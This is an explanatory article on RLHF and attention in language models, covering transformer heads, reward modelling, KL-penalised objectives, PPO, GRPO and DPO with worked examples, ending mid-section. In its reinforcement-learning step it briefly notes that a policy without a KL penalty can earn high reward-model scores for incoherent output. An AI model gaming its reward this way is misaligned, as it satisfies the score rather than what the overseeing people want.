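# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and attention in language models

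## What are attention and RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its responses higher. Attention is the mechanism inside the language model that carries information from one part of a text to another. The score applies only to the finished response and doesn't specify which parts of the prompt the model should draw on, so any change that RLHF makes to attention is a by-product.

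### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on all the tokens before it.

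Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, first the outputs of the attention heads and then the output of an MLP layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

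An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this separately at every position, using the same matrices. In a standard transformer, only the attention heads move information between tokens, so an MLP layer can use information from another token only after a head has moved it to that position.

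### How an attention head works

A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position, using three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position and the keys at all the positions it can read determine where the head looks. The values determine what it copies. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

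where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and dₖ is the length of a key vector.

This example uses invented numbers for an attention head at the last word of the sentence "The old dog barked", with each word counted as one token. Keys have length four, so the head divides each query-key product by two. Values have length two to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √dₖ | Exponential | Weight | Value |
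|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |
| old | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | (0, 2) |
| dog | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.76 | (4, 0) |
| barked | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, and dividing each by that total gives the weights, which sum to one. These four weights are the head's attention pattern at "barked". The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives roughly (3.1, 0.3). This vector is mostly the value of "dog", with small contributions from the other words. A last matrix converts it to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the converted vector to the stream at "barked". Later layers at that position can now use the fact that the one barking is a dog.

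At "barked", the head can use all four words because "barked" comes last. At "old", it can use only "The" and "old", since a language model must predict each token from the ones before it. To enforce this, the model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The scores are divided by √dₖ because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. Training adjusts the matrices by following gradients, so a head in that region would hardly learn.

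Different matrices determine which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. Ferrando and colleagues treat the query and key matrices as one unit, the QK circuit, and the value and output matrices as another, the OV circuit. If further training changed only the value of "dog" in the table, to (0, 0), the head would still give "dog" a weight of 0.76, but its output would fall to about (0.1, 0.3), with no contribution from "dog". The attention pattern alone would not show this change.

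A model runs many heads in parallel in each layer. The original transformer had eight per attention layer. Each head used vectors of length 64, and the residual stream had a width of 512. Separate heads can attend to different tokens at once, whereas a single head would have to average over them.

### The RLHF pipeline

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard RLHF pipeline, which follows pretraining, into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation. The prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old", which Lambert (2026) uses in the talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, can illustrate each stage.

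In **pretraining**, the model first learns to predict the next token on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues the text it is given. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied the name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Given the moon prompt, a base model might well produce a second exercise in the same style, because its training text contains lists of exercises.

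**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers next collect example responses and train the model to assign them higher probability, token by token. For the moon prompt, somebody writes a good explanation for a child and the model learns to imitate it. After SFT, the model answers the prompt instead of continuing it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 13,000 training prompts for this step, some from labellers and others from customers of OpenAI, the company that developed the model.

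**Human comparisons.** The fine-tuned model now writes several responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. In Lambert's example, the first response reads like an encyclopaedia entry on the Apollo programme, and the second tells of a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. A labeller who remembers that the answer is for a six-year-old picks the second. Ouyang and colleagues sped up the work by having labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields six to 36 pairs per prompt. They collected rankings for 33,000 training prompts from about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

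A comparison between responses carries little information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that the chosen response need only be better than the alternatives shown, and that every response in a comparison may be wrong. The label also doesn't record why the annotator chose a response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a real pair in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second reply, but the label alone does not show whether this was because it was correct, fuller or more cautious.

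**The reward model.** A second model learns to predict these choices. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from an SFT model by removing the final layer, which produces the scores for the next token, and training the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response together. Developers usually fit this number with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response B to response A is

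P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person actually made. Suppose the reward model scores the encyclopaedic answer 0.5 and the childlike one 1.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the labeller picks the childlike answer is 73%, and the loss if that happens is 0.31. Had the labeller picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pulled the two scores together more strongly.

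Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. They also tested how well the reward models generalised from one group of labellers to another. The models predicted preferences correctly 72.4% of the time for labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the time for labellers left out of training.

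**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step, the language model, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy, samples a response to the moon prompt. The reward model scores it, so nobody has to write or compare responses. An algorithm (PPO in these early systems) then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Training also subtracts a penalty from the score, based on a measure called the KL divergence. The penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. Without it, the policy can start producing text unlike anything the reward model has learned to judge, and get high scores for incoherent output. The reward model gives only one score, when the response is complete, and no person or program marks "6-year-old" as the part of the prompt that mattered.

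Developers can repeat the last three steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and training a new reward model on them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they rarely stop after one pass in production.

### History

Researchers were training agents on human scores by 2008, but the present method descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which covered Atari games and simulated robots. Labellers watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The researchers fitted the reward with the Bradley-Terry model and likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. *Fine-Tuning Language Models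 from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models. It used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and 720 attention heads, 20 in each of its 36 layers. Some 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its stories, while summarising took 60,000. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers also supervised the labellers more closely than in the earlier work, where labellers' judgements had often differed from the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same steps to GPT-3 across a much broader range of tasks and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Most of their prompts came from requests that customers had sent to earlier versions of these models. Later chatbots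 used the same three steps as a template.

### Post-training in 2026

Developers now call all training after pretraining "post-training", which includes RLHF in the strict sense. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) classifies the main methods by where the feedback comes from and whether the model trains on its own newly generated responses.

| Method | Source of the feedback | Separate reward model | Fresh responses during training |
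|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another AI model | Yes, in the original form | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | People or AI models, in pairs collected beforehand | No | No, in the basic form |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | A program that checks the answer | No | Yes |

Developers choose between the methods largely by whether a program can check the answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with RLVR and without RLHF, because a program could verify the answer to every prompt in its training data and a learned reward model would only have added noise. No program can check whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old, so developers still need preferences for prompts of that kind.

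Most pipelines therefore combine methods. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and measured gains at each stage. They published the checkpoints from every stage, so anyone can compare a model before and after each kind of training. Little of the preference data in the Olmo 3 family comes from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO stage used 125,000 pairs that set a stronger model's response against a weaker one's, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

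NVIDIA has kept RLHF but changed where it comes in training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, RLHF is a separate stage that follows two rounds of reinforcement learning on other tasks and aims to improve instruction-following and interaction. By October, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company was running RLVR and RLHF together for the larger model, Super, and sending each response to whichever verifier or reward model fitted its task. It also trained a specialist "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF on newly collected preference data. Super then learned from this teacher and several others by distillation. It wrote responses, and training raised the probability of each token to which the relevant teacher gave a higher probability than Super did. Some of the preference data's influence on the finished model therefore came indirectly, through the alignment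 teacher.

Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI feedback is unknown for the leading commercial models. This makes it hard to attribute a finished chatbot's habits to human preferences in particular. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a single DPO or RLVR stage gives cleaner evidence, but only about that method. A change in attention under either method may not occur under RLHF, because the reward in RLVR contains no human judgement of style or tone, and in basic DPO the model never trains on its own new responses.

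### Two senses of "attend"

A model can attend to a piece of information in two senses. In the behavioural sense, the model's answer depends on the information. The test is to change the information and see whether the answer changes. For example, replacing "6-year-old" with "physicist" in the moon prompt will change the answer of a model that attends to the audience. In the internal sense, attention heads give a large weight to the tokens that carry the information. The test is to read the attention patterns. The weight has to be large because softmax gives every token the head can read a weight above zero.

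A head can give a token a large weight without affecting the answer. This happens in the altered example above, where "dog" kept its weight of 0.76 but lost its value. It can also happen when a head copies something that later layers cancel or don't use. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers have generally considered raw attention weights an unfaithful explanation of what a model does.

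The answer can also depend on a token to which the final position gives almost no weight. In "The old dog barked", a head in an early layer might copy the dog's age from "old" into the residual stream at "dog". A later head at "barked" that attends only to "dog" then picks up both the animal and its age. Only attention heads move information between positions, so some head must have attended to "old", but the attention pattern at "barked" would not show this. A small weight can also matter if the value it multiplies is large.

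Suppose RLHF has made a model's account of the moon landing depend more on the words "6-year-old" than it did after SFT. Attention heads may now give those words more weight. They may instead give them the same weight but copy different information from them, or the MLP layers may respond more strongly to information the heads were already copying.

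## How does preference optimisation differ from likelihood maximisation?

Likelihood maximisation trains a model to reproduce a dataset, so a response becomes more probable the more often it occurs there. Pretraining and SFT work this way. RLHF instead trains a model towards responses that score well, starting from what the model already tends to write. DPO also maximises a likelihood, but that of people's choices between responses rather than of the text itself.

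### The two objectives

SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over a dataset, where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the example response y after the prompt x.

Suppose the examples come from some distribution p, such as everything labellers might write in answer to the moon prompt. The KL divergence between p and another distribution q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

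where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the model π in place of q, the formula splits into Σ p(y) log p(y), which training cannot change, minus Σ p(y) log π(y), the average log-probability that the model gives to the data. Maximising likelihood therefore minimises KL(p ‖ π). With the data distribution in first place, researchers call this the forward KL.

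For RLHF, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model, and E is an average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself samples. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference model. The policy is now the first argument of the divergence, which makes it a reverse KL. The objective contains no example responses, and the human comparisons affect it only through r.

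Without the KL penalty, the best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because any probability given to a second-best response lowers the expected reward. Earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation had found milder forms, in which text became less fluent and less varied.

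### The optimum of the RLHF objective

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's samples, the objective is a single average:

E[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β) brings the reward inside the logarithm:

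minimise E[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then to minimise KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

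RLHF thus fits the model to a target distribution, as SFT does. But there is no dataset of samples from π*, and computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt scales Z and the numerator of π* by the same factor, which leaves π* unchanged. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, and these are therefore enough to define π*.

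### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference model can give only three answers to the moon prompt. Response A is the encyclopaedia entry, B is the story of the special rocket, and C is a better story that also explains why the astronauts went. The probabilities and rewards are invented.

| | Reference model | Reward | SFT on winners | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
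| Response A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Response B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Response C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | | 54% | 62% | 72% |

For the SFT column, the reference model writes two responses, a person picks one as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and the model trains on the winner. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that the exact target for each response is its reference probability times its average chance of beating another draw from the same model, rescaled so that the targets sum to one. C beats A 88% of the time, B 73% of the time and another copy of C half the time. Weighted by how often each opponent turns up, C's average is 80%. The averages for B and A are 62% and 39%. Multiplying these averages by the reference probabilities (0.1 for C, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for A) and rescaling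 gives the column. A is the worst answer but remains the most common, because it appears in so many pairs that it still supplies 47% of the winners.

For RLHF at β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 2.15. Halving β squares the multipliers and leaves C with most of the probability.

SFT on winners multiplies a response's probability by twice its win rate, because a draw from the reference model beats another draw half the time on average. The factor so cannot exceed two, while RLHF multiplies the probability of C by 3.4 at β = 1 and by 6.6 at β = 0.5. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that SFT on winners raises the win rate above 50% by exactly twice the variance of the responses' average win rates. In this example, the win rate rises to 54%, while a model that always answered C would win 80% of the time.

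This limit comes from the dataset, not from likelihood maximisation itself. SFT on samples from π* would have the same optimum as RLHF. Zhang and Ranganath extend the theorem to other ways of selecting data and find that stricter filters can produce larger gains.

The example also shows how the penalty prevents collapse. At β = 1, the RLHF policy has an average reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.77. Always answering C would raise the reward to 2, but the penalty would be 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, because C had a probability of one in ten under the reference model. The total would be −0.30, which is worse than the 0.50 from leaving the reference model unchanged. In practice, developers choose β by experiment. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, but the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

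### RLHF as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* literally as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence.

The evidence is a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is good, and exp(r) is the probability that it is. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or less, which can be ensured by subtracting a constant from them. For instance, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, π* describes what the original model would write given that the text is inoffensive.

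In the example at β = 1, subtracting two from every reward gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1 of being good. If answers are drawn from the reference model and each is kept with that probability, the kept answers contain A, B and C in the proportions 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. These match the RLHF column, though no reinforcement learning was used. Korbak and colleagues treat such filtering as another way to approximate the same posterior, and conclude that choosing a target and approximating it are separate problems. A finished model can disappoint because the reward didn't reflect what people want, or because training never reached π*.

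The analogy is imperfect because enough data outweigh the prior in ordinary Bayesian inference, whereas the reference model keeps the same influence however many comparisons are collected. More comparisons make r more accurate but don't change β. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that this is a flaw in the objective itself. As data accumulate, developers must either shrink β towards zero, which leads to a model that always gives the same answer, or keep β fixed and accept that the reference model hinders learning.

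*Beyond RLHF* proposes to assume instead that preferences reveal the probabilities of an ideal language model m:

P(a preferred to b) = m(a)^γ / ( m(a)^γ + m(b)^γ )

With γ = 1, the ideal model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whatever the reference model does. This removes the dilemma, but it assumes that if people prefer B to A 73% of the time, a good model should write B 2.7 times as often as A. That is a strong assumption, because a preference between two answers isn't obviously evidence of how often a model should give each.

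Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account also gives little guidance on settings such as β and does not explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Forward and reverse KL

Multiplying the derived expression by −β shows that the RLHF objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). This KL term is the reverse KL, with the policy first, because the objective averages over the policy's own samples. The forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), would average over samples from π*. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that drawing such samples is intractable, which is why PPO, GRPO and similar methods minimise the reverse KL.

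In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) discusses one approximation to the forward KL, Generative Distributional Control, and reports results comparable with those of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. He uses it to argue that RLHF succeeds because it fits a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

If the model can represent π* exactly and training reaches it, the direction of the divergence makes no difference, since both divergences are then zero. Real training falls short of π*, so the direction affects which errors the model makes. Suppose π* assigns probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 to two good answers and 0.01 to a garbled one, and the model can adopt only one of two policies.

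| Policy | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the first good answer | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| All three answers equally | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favours the even policy, because it averages over the target and heavily penalises a model that almost never gives the second good answer. Reverse KL favours the narrow policy, because it averages over what the model writes. It heavily penalises frequent garbled answers, but an answer the model has stopped giving adds almost nothing to it. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability.

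The penalty that ties the policy to the reference model has the same asymmetry. According to *ARMOR* (2026), it discourages responses that the reference model would rarely give, but does not penalise the policy for dropping valid ones. Under standard penalties, the policies in its experiments discarded alternative lines of reasoning, performance fell, and the forward KL from the reference model rose much higher. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the model cannot represent the target exactly, the objective pushes the policy towards ever fewer valid outputs as β shrinks.

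Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. They model a language model's behaviour as a mixture of an old skill and a new one. Training with forward KL on examples of the new skill drives the old skill's weight to zero, while reverse KL preserves it.

However, the SFT target in that comparison contains only the new skill, while the reinforcement learning target contains both skills by construction. If the skills do not overlap and w is the weight of the old one, the SFT loss includes the term log(1/(1 − w)), which training can reduce only by shrinking w. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that if a tenth of the SFT examples come from the old skill, the best w becomes a tenth. So the model keeps the old skill because the target includes it, not because the KL is reversed. In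 RLHF, the reference model is a factor in π*, which keeps its behaviours in the target unless their rewards are much lower than those of the alternatives. RLHF can therefore forget less than SFT on narrow data and still reduce the variety of answers to a prompt.

### How the gradients differ

Let ∇log π(y) be the direction in which a change of parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of response y. SFT follows the average of this direction over the dataset:

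E[ ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from the data

In RLHF, changing the parameters also changes which responses the policy samples. The gradient of the expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is Σ r(y) ∇π(y), and by the chain rule ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). The result is the policy gradient:

E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from the policy

Both formulas contain the same direction, but RLHF takes its responses from the model itself and weights each one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, uses this form to compare training methods by where their responses come from and what coefficient multiplies the gradient. In SFT the coefficient is always one. Online rejection sampling is an intermediate method in which the current model writes the responses, and the coefficient is one for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones.

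Reinforcement learning algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce the noise from sampling. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own samples is zero. When the baseline is the expected reward, the difference is the advantage, which measures how much better than expected a response was.

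To include the KL penalty, an algorithm can replace r(y) with r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Korbak points out that this is not a standard reinforcement learning reward, because it depends on the parameters being trained. This dependence adds a term to the gradient equal to −β times the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero.

In the three-response example, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the average reward is 0.5. The advantages of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Each time the policy samples A, the update lowers A's probability. SFT on winners has no negative weights, so A loses probability only because updates on B and C raise theirs and the probabilities must sum to one.

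At the β = 1 optimum, the reward minus the penalty is 0.77 for all three responses. C has a higher reward than A, but it also has a penalty of 1.23 because its probability has risen above the reference level. A's probability has fallen below that level, which adds 0.77 to its reward. Because the three totals are equal, all the advantages are zero and so is the average gradient.

Because the policy learns only from what it samples, the closed-form optimum can overstate what training achieves. The policy initially samples C one time in ten, which is often enough to learn from it. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion could have a substantial probability under π* if its reward were high enough, but the policy would probably never sample it.

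### PPO and GRPO

The exact expected reward is unknown, since nobody can score every response the policy might give. PPO and GRPO estimate it differently.

PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. It computes an advantage for each token from the rewards that follow and the value function's predictions. In the usual RLHF set-up, only the last token receives the reward model's score, while every token has its own KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* identifies two drawbacks of the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train accurately for every token when only the last one receives a score.

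GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a group of four responses contains A, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The advantages are about −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. In the basic version of GRPO, every token receives its response's advantage. A group with identical rewards provides no reward signal, because every reward equals the mean. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. GRPO is common in RLVR but works with any score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it in general post-training and credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences.

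Both algorithms may take several steps on one batch of responses, during which the policy becomes slightly different from the model that generated them. To correct for this, they multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They also clip this ratio, so that once it has moved in the favourable direction by more than a set fraction, changing the token's probability further doesn't improve the objective. Clipping limits how much the policy changes in a single round of updates, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model.

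GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defines it subtracts the KL penalty from the objective directly instead of from the reward, and estimates the divergence with the formula

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

for each sampled token. Averaged over the policy's samples, this gives the correct reverse KL, with less noise than the plain log-ratio. Its gradient is a different matter. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that differentiating this estimate gives the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction from the one intended. The logarithm's contribution averages to zero, as before. The contribution of π_ref/π averages to −E[ ∇log π(y) ] with y drawn from the reference model, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). In effect, the penalty trains the policy by maximum likelihood on what the reference model would have written.

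This changes the optimum. In the example with β = 1, maximising the reward minus the forward KL would give probabilities of about 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 from the closed form. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested several ways of estimating the penalty in RLVR. Estimators with biased gradients could make training unstable or cause it to collapse, while those with unbiased gradients produced better models. The formula for π* therefore describes the optimum of the standard objective, which a given piece of training code may not be optimising.

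### DPO as a likelihood over comparisons

DPO starts from the closed-form optimum and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms of π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

A reward function and its optimal policy therefore carry the same information, apart from a constant for each prompt. Z is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels:

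P(B preferred to A) = σ( β log( π*(B) / π_ref(B) ) − β log( π*(A) / π_ref(A) ) )

Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy under training and minimise the average of minus the logarithm of this probability over a set of human comparisons. For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can still represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can express, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

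Suppose a person preferred C to A, again with β = 1. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of this choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the policy reaches the RLHF optimum, the logarithm is 1.23 for C and −0.77 for A. They differ by 2, the true difference in reward, so the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

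DPO is thus maximum likelihood estimation, but the data it fits are the labels. The loss treats the two responses as given and asks only how probable the person's choice between them was. SFT on the same winner would raise the probability of each of its tokens, whether or not the losing response contained the same ones. The gradient of the DPO loss instead raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, both with the weight

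β σ( β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) − β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) )

The weight is largest when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes confident in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of winners and lowering that of losers without this weight. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

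DPO uses negative weights, as the policy gradient does, and a fixed dataset, as SFT does. According to Zhang and Ranganath, it has the same target distribution as RLHF, though a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. One reason is that a likelihood over comparisons barely constrains the probability of either response. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the loss at β = 1 still falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The probability removed from both goes to other responses, which the comparison does not cover.

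## Why can reinforcement learning beat direct fitting of the same preferences?

DPO fits the policy directly to people's choices, whereas RLHF first fits a reward model to those choices. This extra step can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model learns only from the same comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which the two-step method still produced better models, and try to explain why.

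### The equivalence theorem

Any policy can serve as a reward model if the log-probability it gives to a response counts as the score. Swamy and colleagues use this fact to compare the two routes. Their first theorem makes three assumptions:

- The reward model and the policy can express the same scoring functions.
- Every training step reaches its exact optimum.
- There is no reference model. The policy instead gets a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability.

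Under these assumptions, reinforcement learning against the fitted reward model produces the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. This holds for any dataset, however small or unrepresentative.

In the proof, fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly both maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the same comparisons over the same set of functions. Both must therefore find the same function, r(y) = log π_mle(y), where π_mle is the directly fitted policy. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus has the optimum exp(r(y))/Z, which is the closed form for RLHF with a uniform reference model. Substituting r gives π_mle(y)/Z. The probabilities π_mle(y) already sum to one, so Z is 1 and reinforcement learning returns the directly fitted policy.

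The three moon-landing responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Direct fitting on unlimited data would give them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The logarithms of these probabilities are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, which are spaced one apart, as the rewards are. A reward model restricted to the same functions would learn these logarithms as its scores, and reinforcement learning would turn them back into the same probabilities.

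A second theorem extends the result to DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty. It also assumes that the model can represent the policies that best fit the comparisons out of all possible policies, both with and without a reference model.

### When the equivalence fails

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when the models can't represent the right answer. They still assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and they judge each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

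| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the true optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

When only the policy is too limited, RLHF still learns the exact reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose log-probabilities best predict people's choices, which may not be the one that writes the best responses. DPO has the advantage when the reward model is too small instead. Shi and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. If both models are too limited but can express the same functions, RLHF and DPO again perform equally well, and a version of DPO that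 trains on new responses can beat both.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO hides a further condition. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the closed-form optimum implies

log( π*(y_w) / π*(y_l) ) = log( π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ) + ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ) / β

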